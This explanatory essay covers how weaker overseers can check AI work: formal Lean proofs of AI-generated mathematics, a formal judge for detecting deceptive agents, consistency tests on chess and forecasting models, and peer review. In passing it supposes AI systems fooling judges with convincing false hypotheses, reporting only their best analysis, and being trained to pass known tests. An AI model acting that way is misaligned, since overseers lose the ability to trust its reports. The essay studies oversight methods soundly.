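In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows like a higher power of *n*. A group of mathematicians that included Noga Alon and W. T. Gowers published a shorter version of the proof on the same day, having verified it themselves. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) contrasts this quick acceptance with what happened in August, when OpenAI published ten more results.

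Each of the ten results came with a Lean certificate, a formal proof that anyone can check. One result settled a long-standing open problem in group theory by establishing that non-sofic groups exist. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recounts finding his own joint work with Gábor Kun at a crucial step, and explaining the new ideas to other mathematicians a few days later. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. One reviewer had reported an error but withdrew it, because the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success.

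On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code, though DeMillo and Lipton put the number of machine-verified papers at 162. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

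Before relying on such a paper, Buzzard would check, among other things, that the formal statement matches the one in the paper and that the code compiles. In November he wrote that for many of the papers nobody had yet done all of these checks, though he had no reason to think they would fail.

In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of a single counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers claim that there are infinitely many. Readers who see "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the check also covers the larger claim.

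### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the health ministry wants proof that its payment software never spends more than its budget. A model supplies this theorem, which Lean accepts:

```
theorem never_overspends (budget spent : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ budget - spent := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem holds for any software, although the formula seems to mean that the money left over is never negative. ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards, which include no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction there to stop at zero. If the budget is 100 and the software spends 900, `budget - spent` equals 0 and the theorem still holds. The ministry needed a proof of `spent ≤ budget`, which would have required the model to prove something about the software.

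Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, an overseer therefore has less reason to worry that the formal statement is too strong than that it is too weak.

Such mistakes are common. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) reports that an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including theorems that were true but empty. All had passed the machine check. An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis depended on the value that Lean assigns to the zeta function at a point where the function is undefined. Had that value been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Mathematicians found that it was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes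 the point.

One way to check whether a Lean statement matches the original claim is to translate it back into English. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translated each Lean statement literally, without repairing any mistakes, and another compared the translation with the original claim. This helps an overseer who can't read Lean, but the overseer then depends on two models, and either might miss that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero.

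### Validity, faithfulness and significance

Kallel and El Louadi separate three questions that people run together when they call a proof verified:

- *Validity of the derivation*: does the proof establish the formal statement? The kernel answers this.
- *Faithfulness*: does the formal statement, with all its definitions, mean what the informal question means? Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to judge.
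- *Significance*: is the result new, and does it matter? This is for the research community to decide over time.

They then measured the ten August results and found that the proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement of one disputed result was 223 lines long, which a qualified reader could read in an afternoon.

The definitions were the difficult part. OpenAI's model had written 218 of them for the statements, even though Mathlib was available. The statement about non-sofic groups needed only three, but the one about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, had 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and NP. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning, and few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to do so. OpenAI's records list the whole release as "agent-reviewed",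 meaning an AI system had reviewed it.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement is faithful to an informal question. A mechanical comparison would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. They take the argument from James Fetzer, who used it in 1988 against the idea that a proof could guarantee how a physical computer behaves.

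The argument shows that people must use their judgement at some point, but they don't have to do so again for every theorem. The Riemann proof used Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which experts had written and examined before the proof existed, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also used other formal proofs to link the result to statements in ordinary arithmetic that do not mention the zeta function's zeros, which gives more people a version they can read.

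Less familiar subjects lack this advantage. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what is already in Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of its code contain the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

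### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the August results showed how hard it can be to settle a disagreement about faithfulness. It disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made around 1980. A group is a structure that describes symmetries. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if the groups meet two conditions, ICC and property (T). OpenAI's model constructed an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and give the same algebra. Its Lean proof was 37,000 lines long.

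The next day J. L. Nielsen published a critique. 梦晨 describes its argument, which went roughly as follows:

1. ICC requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, the elements it turns into under the group's other symmetries.
2. One of the groups described in OpenAI's paper has extra central elements. A central element has no conjugate but itself, so this group is not ICC. Nielsen argued that it lacks property (T) too.
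3. The lemmas in the Lean code that establish ICC concern a transformed version of the group and may not cover the central elements.
4. So the code either misdefines property (T), proves the conditions for only part of the group, or describes a different group from the paper's.

Nielsen also wrote these objections in Lean, and they compiled. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory, and people began to doubt that its author's institution existed. Four weeks later, according to Kallel and El Louadi, there was still no public record that a specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant. Some people had asked language models which side was right.

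The formal theorem rules out much of the critique. Kallel and El Louadi found that the theorem states the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. The kernel checks how the lemmas fit together, so if it accepted a proof that the groups satisfy ICC, the lemmas must cover every element. If the code describes different groups from the paper's, the paper needs correcting, but the groups in the code still disprove the conjecture. Two compiled proofs can both be right if they concern different groups.

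The definitions still need to be checked, and the statement has 22 of its own. One of them, the definition of property (T), covers only spaces at the same level as the group in Lean's hierarchy of sizes. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether this restriction matters. They also think that reading the statement cannot settle whether the ICC lemmas apply to the groups the model constructed. That seems too pessimistic, because the theorem asserts that suitable groups exist, so a reader who trusts the kernel and the definitions need not know how the model built the groups.

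Sienicki and Sienicki report that another researcher, independent of OpenAI but helped by an AI model, has since constructed a pair of groups that also disproves the conjecture. The critique was therefore a false alarm about the conjecture itself, but it took weeks and a second counterexample to show this. As of September, nobody had independently reproduced the infinite family.

### Proof as a social process

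In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it. Formal proofs of computer programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this. DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to OpenAI's October papers, which they call industrial pollution. They say a Lean verdict carries a single bit of information, accepted or not, and a proof nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all". They want AI developers to pick one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer the audience's questions.

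Their point about definitions is well supported. Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces has *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula fails for a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out exactly which solids the formula covers, and a proof assistant would have accepted whatever definition they gave it at the start.

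The rest of DeMillo and Lipton's case is weaker. They cite the withdrawn papers as evidence that the automated process is fragile, but those papers had no Lean code. The year's events also count against their claim that machine-made proofs teach people nothing. Thom and Kun used the ideas behind the non-sofic result to find further examples. Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, a rewrite had cut it to 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of its original length, and mathematicians were proposing a joint project to produce a version that people can read.

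Fukui replies that the social process now happens at different times. People do much of the checking before the proof exists, when they agree on the formal statement, and much of the work of understanding afterwards. He also doubts that the old process was as reliable as its defenders suggest. Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, passed peer review and appeared in a journal in 2021, but most mathematicians do not accept it because two experts reported a gap in 2018.

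Much of this disagreement is about what mathematics is for. An overseer only has to decide whether to accept a result, and a reliable yes-or-no verdict from a proof checker helps a great deal with that. DeMillo and Lipton are right that an overseer who has only that verdict will not know why the theorem is true.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a subtler objection. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He follows an account of deduction as a dialogue between someone who tries to prove a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but relying on it does not satisfy mathematicians' own doubts, and he thinks they do not know a result until those doubts are satisfied.

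He is right that almost everyone who relies on Lean takes the kernel and the definitions on trust. But people can test this authority in ways they can't test an expert's opinion. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check, and separately written kernels can confirm it. A weak overseer's alternative is usually to trust the prover, which is also an appeal to authority.

### Beyond mathematics

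The method extends most directly to software, since a program is already a formal object. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated commercially used cryptographic code into Lean, and AI systems then proved that the code meets its mathematical specification. As in the budget example, the usefulness of the proof depends on the quality of the specification.

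Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, apply the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March, and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. FormalJudge then works in four steps:

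1. A language model breaks the request into simple conditions.
2. Ordinary software reads off whatever facts it can from the agent's records, and the model extracts the rest. Here the total cost is $750, the arrival date 16 March and the check-in date 15 March.
3. The system writes the facts and conditions in Dafny, a formal language for checking programs.
4. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas hold, finds that the cost is within budget but the check-in date is too early, so it rejects the booking.

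The example also contains a formalisation error. The user wanted the hotel stay to start on the day of arrival, but the formal condition requires only that check-in is no earlier than arrival. A booking from 20 March would meet this condition but leave the traveller without a room for four nights.

In the most relevant test, Qwen-2.5 models judged whether agents from the same family had acted deceptively. The models ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and half the records in each set were deceptive. Judges that read the records without the solver were right 78–85% of the time about the smallest agents and 62–71% about the largest. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and even the smallest judge scored above 90% on the largest agents.

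The scores measure agreement with a majority vote of three frontier models, so the correct answers came from judges much stronger than the one under test. If one run in 100 were deceptive, instead of half, and FormalJudge had error rates of 5% in each direction, only about 16% of its flags would be correct. On two other tests, the judge was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy ranged from 64% to 84%. Opus was also one of the three models that voted on the correct answers.

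It is also unclear how much the solver contributes. With Opus as judge and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, FormalJudge scored 94% on the deception test, compared with 75% when the judge wrote ordinary Python programs to check the records. But Python can compare two dates as reliably as a solver, so much of the gain may come from asking the model narrow questions, one at a time.

A small judge still has to turn the request into the right conditions and read the facts correctly. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from these two steps. They describe the design as immune to persuasion because the solver does not use the agent's explanations. This is true of the solver, but the judge can still misread the records, and the solver will then derive a valid conclusion from a false premise.

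Formalisation can also expose a missing premise. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal reviewer found no error but thought the argument was probably wrong, and advised formalising it in Lean. While formalising it, Fukui had to state the last step as a separate claim and saw that the manuscript had never proved it.

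The argument on page 23 of the heat-pump report has a similar gap. To derive the conclusion formally, the model would have to add a premise, for example that households with and without heat pumps would otherwise have had the same death rate. The official who missed the flaw in forty pages of prose might well question that premise. The kernel could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise, but only data about the households could show whether the premise is true.

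## Experiments, known answers and consistency tests

An overseer who can't follow an argument may still be able to test its conclusion. They can derive a prediction from the conclusion, set up a situation in which the prediction could fail, and see whether it does.

If the heat-pump report is right, the ministry's trial in a random half of its districts should prevent about 150 deaths a year, half the national figure. Random selection spreads richer households and everything else that affects mortality roughly evenly between the two halves. The mistake on page 23 therefore can't distort the result, even if the official doesn't know about it.

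### What an experiment needs

An experiment needs a measurable outcome, which rules out some questions, such as how much a ministry should spend to save one life. Deaths are easy to count, but it is hard to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose 30,000 people die in an ordinary winter, about 15,000 in each half of the country. If the report is right, the subsidised half will have 150 fewer deaths. But the gap between the halves also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √30,000, or 173, so one winter's result would be weak evidence. Under the usual conventions (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive in either direction), the trial would have to run for more than ten winters, and the official has until Friday.

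Sometimes a single step of the argument makes a prediction that is quicker to test. Page 23 attributes the whole difference in mortality between buyers and non-buyers to heating. If so, the difference should almost vanish in May and September, when few homes need heating or cooling. Someone has to think of this test, but it takes only an afternoon, and the ministry may already have the monthly figures. If buyers also died less often in May, something other than heating must explain at least part of the difference.

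Testing a plan by trying it also requires that failure be tolerable. A subsidy that doesn't work wastes money, but the ministry can stop paying it, whereas nobody can safely test a plan for containing a dangerous virus by releasing the virus. A small or simulated trial is safer, but the overseer then has to judge whether it resembles the real case closely enough, and that judgement may depend on the reasoning the trial was supposed to replace.

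### What a correct answer shows about the reasoning

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often flawed reasoning still led to the right answer on physics problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists looked for the first false step in each of 174 solutions, and two AI models debated all 237. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

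| | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 83 | 24 | 107 |
| Sound solutions | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Total | 83 | 154 | 237 |

An outcome check that rejected every wrong answer would detect 78% of these flawed solutions with no false alarms. It would reduce the share of flawed solutions from 45% to 16% among those accepted.

Most of the 24 flaws it missed were minor. In eight solutions, the model made the error while exploring an approach or repaired it later. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer. In only two solutions did the model have no valid argument for its answer. In one of these, part of the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player attaches a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The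 answer was correct because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

These questions suit an outcome check because they have exact answers that are hard to guess. If a report predicted that subsidies would reduce deaths but not by how many, flawed reasoning could more easily lead to a correct prediction.

The choice of test matters too. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) studied AI tutors that look for misunderstandings in pupils' reasoning but tend to treat a correct answer as proof that the reasoning was correct. Of these cases, 71% came from two questions in which common mistakes happen to give the right number. A teacher could replace those questions, and the ministry should likewise prefer an experiment in which a likely mistake would change the result. If it tested the report by comparing buyers with non-buyers in another region, the buyers there would probably be richer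 too, and the report would pass even if its reasoning were wrong.

### Judges who know the answer

Researchers who evaluate AI judges often give them a trusted answer to help them check a solution. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this makes judges better at checking the reasoning, using eight AI models from the fairly small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. Each judge reviewed the solutions without the correct answer and, separately, with it. When given the answer, the judges were also warned that a solution can end correctly and still contain a false step.

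| Average of the eight judges | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 62% | 84% |
| False alarm rate | 35% | 24% |
| Flawed solutions where the judge named the exact first false step | 26% | 38% |

The judges behind these averages differed widely. Without the answer, Fable 5 caught 73% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97%, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the sound solutions.

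The improvement in detection came from solutions with wrong answers, where the average detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, the rate fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the answer helped judges with these solutions, but it doesn't establish that the answer made them worse.

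The researchers also calculated how a program would do if it only compared each final answer with the correct one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions passed, would be 89%. The judges averaged 80% when given the correct answer and 64% without it. A judge can therefore do well in such an evaluation without being very good at checking reasoning.

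In a second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges false answers and said these answers were known to be correct. For 82 solutions with wrong final answers, the false answer matched the solution's own. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a judge with no answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The judges passed the solution in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the matching false answer.

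The researchers also gave the judges false answers that contradicted 50 solutions with no known errors. The flag rate rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the judges blamed a step in the middle of the solution.

More capable judges were just as vulnerable. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong solutions when it had no answer to compare them with, and 19% when it had a false answer that matched the solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% and 27%.

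A judge can reasonably rely on a reliable answer, but published answers are often unreliable. Of 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers before running the main experiment, but other users of the test may not. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI models that mark physics exams, which sometimes gave no marks to correct work when the reference solution was wrong.

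It may help to have the judge give a verdict on the solution before seeing the true answer. Judges who did this and could then revise their verdict named the exact false step in 42% of flawed solutions, the best result of the main experiment. However, learning that the final answer was correct also led them to withdraw some flags that had been right. An overseer with a trusted answer could keep both verdicts and recheck any solution where they differ.

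The results for correct answers rest on only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of them. The errors were also ordinary mistakes. No model had been trained against these judges, and the judges may detect a smaller share of the errors that survive such training.

### More hypotheses than tests

Trusted answers exist only for questions someone has already settled. A new hypothesis has to be tested by experiment, and AI has made hypotheses much easier to generate without making experiments much easier to run.

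For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week by using AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, since Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that many of the waiting hypotheses seem worth considering, but the survey did not measure their quality.

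In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. The law implies that speeding up one stage of a process can save no more time than that stage took. If finding ideas takes 5% of a project's time, doing it 100 times faster saves 4.95% of the total.

The other stages are hard to speed up. *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that laboratory tests use up samples and instrument time, and that chemical reactions and cultivation take time. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far run mostly chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. A proof assistant can check a proof on a computer, but checking a prediction about a protein's function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific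 Discovery* (2026) therefore expects AI to speed up some disciplines more than others, depending on how far each can remove such obstacles.

Checking AI output takes time even when it requires no laboratory work. Among the surveyed scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that a short answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material can be easy to assess.

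*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends that laboratories unable to test everything choose what to test by plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Even an unreliable judge can help with this choice. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and the laboratory can test only 20. If it picks them at random, it will find about 2 true ones. Suppose instead that a judge first reads all 200 and flags 80% of the false hypotheses and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 18 true hypotheses and 36 false ones, so testing 20 picked at random from these will find 6 or 7 true ones, assuming the tests are accurate.

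The benefit disappears if the system learns to produce false hypotheses that convince the judge. If the judge flags only 20% of the false ones, 162 hypotheses pass, and 20 tests will again find about 2 true ones. Experiments would still expose the false hypotheses, but the laboratory would use most of its capacity testing them.

### Comparing a system's answers with each other

When there is no known answer and an experiment would take too long, an overseer can check whether a system's answers are consistent. Suppose a forecasting model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, then gives a 70% chance that someone else will win. The two probabilities should sum to 100%, so at least one of them is wrong. The overseer can see this without knowing anything about the candidates.

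*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general form of such a test. The overseer needs a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers such that if the questions satisfy *P*, the true answers must satisfy *Q*. In the election example, *P* is "the second question is the negation of the first" and *Q* is "the two probabilities sum to 1". If the questions satisfy *P* but the system's answers violate *Q*, at least one of the answers is wrong.

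Chess was a natural place to try consistency tests because the best programs play far better than any person, but the rules are simple. If White and Black swap positions and it becomes the other side's turn, the player to move faces the same problem as before. A program should therefore give the mirrored position the same evaluation, and even a beginner can check whether it does.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in four ways that should leave the evaluation essentially the same once it is expressed from the same player's point of view. The last three columns give the share of positions whose evaluation changed by more than the stated amount.

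| Change | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring the position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but sometimes serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

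Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation made the failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. The researchers also wrote a program that gradually altered positions to make Leela's evaluations disagree as much as possible. It found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. An overseer who tests a strong system on random examples may therefore miss most of its worst inconsistencies.

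### Consistency tests for forecasts

The same researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on forecasts about events years away, scoring each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counting those above 0.2 as strong. GPT-4 was strongly inconsistent in 11% of the tests that paired a question with its negation, and in 12.5% of those that worded the same question in several ways. It also made series of forecasts for quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as a world-record time, and 16% of these series moved in the wrong direction to a similar degree. The corresponding rates for GPT-3.5-turbo were 53%, 31% and 42%.

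GPT-4 did much worse with conditional probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *A* given *B* times the probability of *B* must equal the probability of *B* given *A* times the probability of *A*. GPT-4's answers strongly violated this rule in 59% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are now obsolete, but the pattern suggests that harder consistency tests can still reveal errors in a system that passes easier ones.

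In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the method to ten tests and measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a forecaster gives each main party a 60% chance of winning the US presidency, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents apiece, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

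The exact measure uses a market whose prices respond to trades. If the forecaster gives probability *a* to an event and *b* to its negation, the trader's guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

This is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a test. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, even though both sums are 0.1 away from 1. The second pair implies that the negation has a probability of either 1% or 11%, which is a bigger disagreement to someone placing bets than 50% versus 60%.

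OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, failed 58% of the negation tests and 56% of the paraphrase tests on questions from forecasting websites. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate, using events that happened after the models' training data ended but whose outcomes were already known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Higher Brier scores mean less accurate forecasts. On questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency in conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. Inconsistency on negation was a much less dependable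 guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively. The researchers tested only a limited selection of forecasters, so these figures may not hold for later models.

Some tests predict accuracy poorly partly because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. The researchers note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase tests. By their definitions, it passes seven of the ten tests. It fails the conditional test because it gives a 50% probability to *A* and *B* both happening, while its probability of *A* multiplied by its probability of *B* given *A* is 25%.

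### Consistent but wrong

A forecaster with a coherent but false picture of the world can pass every consistency test. Suppose the official asks the model how many deaths the subsidies would prevent in the north, the south and the whole country. If in both regions the model mistakes the effect of wealth for the effect of heating, the regional figures can still add up to the national one.

Making a system more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. The forecaster became more consistent on the tests used to adjust it, but its accuracy and its results on other tests did not reliably improve. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation,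 strong negation failures fell from 11% to 3%, but strong paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17%. Training a model to pass known consistency tests may therefore make those tests useless as evidence, so an overseer would benefit from keeping some tests secret.

Consistency tests also depend on asking the questions separately, because a model that can see its earlier answer can make the next one fit. The questions must also be related in the way the overseer assumes. If a paraphrase slightly changes the meaning of a question, different answers may both be right, and the test raises a false alarm.

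A genuine failure of a consistency test shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If the model estimates that subsidies would prevent 140 deaths in the north, 120 in the south and 300 nationwide, at least one figure must be wrong, and all three may be. The official can send the report back, but should ask for the evidence behind each figure. If the official asks only for figures that agree, the model can change 300 to 260 and leave page 23 unchanged.

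## Peer review, replication and statistical screening

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor usually asks two or three researchers in the same field to look for problems, a practice called peer review. These reviewers are about as capable as the authors, so their record gives a rough idea of how many flaws an overseer catches when there is almost no capability gap.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

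Editors rarely know which errors a manuscript contains, so they can't tell how many their reviewers miss. Some researchers have measured this by planting errors themselves. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from the reviewers nor asking the reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they found.

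Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment at the medical journal *BMJ*. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and enrolled 607 reviewers, of whom between 418 and 522 reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). After the first paper, some reviewers attended a course or worked through a training package, which helped only slightly. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may improve error detection slightly.

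One serious error is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer doesn't have to find all nine. The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that makes the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not, so most of the second group either missed it or didn't mention it. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier experiment in which 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results of a fictitious manuscript failed to support its conclusions. The flaw on page 23 of the heat-pump report is similar.

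Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, but reviewers miss many natural ones too. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

The planted-error experiments give no false alarm rate, since they counted only the planted errors that reviewers found. Some evidence suggests that reviewers' verdicts on whole papers are erratic. In 2014 and 2021, the large AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). However, the committees also judged novelty and importance, so they could disagree about a paper without either misjudging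 its reasoning.

Reviewers often miss errors for reasons that have little to do with ability. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a 2008 commentary, points out that they seldom have access to the data or the analysis code, and wouldn't have time to check them anyway. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) describes how ten reviewers and advisers at four economics journals assessed a paper Toda had co-written. As far as Toda could tell from their comments, none had read the proofs, one of which was wrong.

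### Repeating the experiment

Peer reviewers read about an experiment, while researchers attempting a *replication* run it again, often with more participants. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, published 100 replications of psychology studies. Of the 97 original studies that reported a statistically significant effect, 35 (36%) did so again when repeated. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Colin Camerer and colleagues later successfully replicated 11 of 18 laboratory experiments from economics journals and 13 of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. In the psychology project and the *Nature* and *Science* project, effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the original studies.

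Peer reviewers had approved all of these papers, but a replication can fail even if the reviewers overlooked nothing. Replications with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect will miss about one in ten, and a real effect may depend on conditions that have changed.

A paper can also report a false result without having any visible flaw. Suppose 20 teams test for an effect that doesn't exist, using a 5% significance threshold. On average, one of them will get a significant result by chance. If only that team publishes, a reviewer can check every line of its paper and find nothing wrong, because the evidence against it is in the other 19 teams' unpublished results. An AI system that runs 20 analyses and reports only the best one creates the same problem within a single report, and the overseer needs a record of all 20 to catch it.

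Replications are slow and expensive, so researchers have tested whether scientists can predict the results. One method is a *prediction market*, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if a particular study replicates. A price of 70 cents suggests that the traders think it has about a 70% chance. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 studies, of which about half replicated. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets correctly predicted the results of 73% of the studies. Averaging estimates collected directly from the participants was almost as accurate, at 71%.

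The traders tended to be too optimistic. In the economics project, they priced all 18 studies above 50 cents, so the market prices did not identify any of the seven that failed to replicate.

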